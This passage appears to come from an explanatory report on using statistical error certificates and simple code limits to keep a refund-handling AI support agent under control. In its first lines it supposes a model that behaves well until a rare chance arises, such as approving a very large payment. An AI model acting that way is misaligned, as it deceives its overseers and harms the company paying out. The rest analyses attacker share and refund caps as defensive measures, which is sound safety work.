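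Sampling real use doesn't help with a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises, such as its first chance to approve a very large payment. The sample will probably contain no such opportunity, and the company can't safely wait for enough of them to occur.

### Why average-case certificates are still useful

Most of the support desk's customers want a correct answer and don't search for questions that get a wrong one past the gate, so the average error rate is a good guide to how many of them will receive a wrong answer. Kaur likewise finds that existing test suites are mostly large enough for harms that occur in about 1 percent of responses.

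In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that people can always find inputs that a machine-learning system gets wrong, so one mistake doesn't show that the system is defective. A system that misclassifies one image in 10,000 may be good enough. But its error rate always applies to a particular mix of inputs, as the warranty questions showed.

The certificate can still contribute to a limit when some of the traffic is hostile. If attackers account for a share h of accepted answers and always succeed, and the certificate covers everyone else, the overall error rate is at most

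h + (1 − h)α.

With h = 0.5 percent and α = 1 percent, this is just under 1.5 percent. The company has to justify its value for h separately, because its old labelled sample doesn't show how many attackers will arrive next month.

A low overall error rate may not prevent large losses if attackers can choose the most expensive failures. For refunds, the company can also limit the damage directly with ordinary code that blocks refunds larger than the order total, sends money only to the card that paid for the order, and passes any refund above $50 to a person. If the code works as intended, an attacker who fools the agent every time still can't get more than $50 from one automatic refund.
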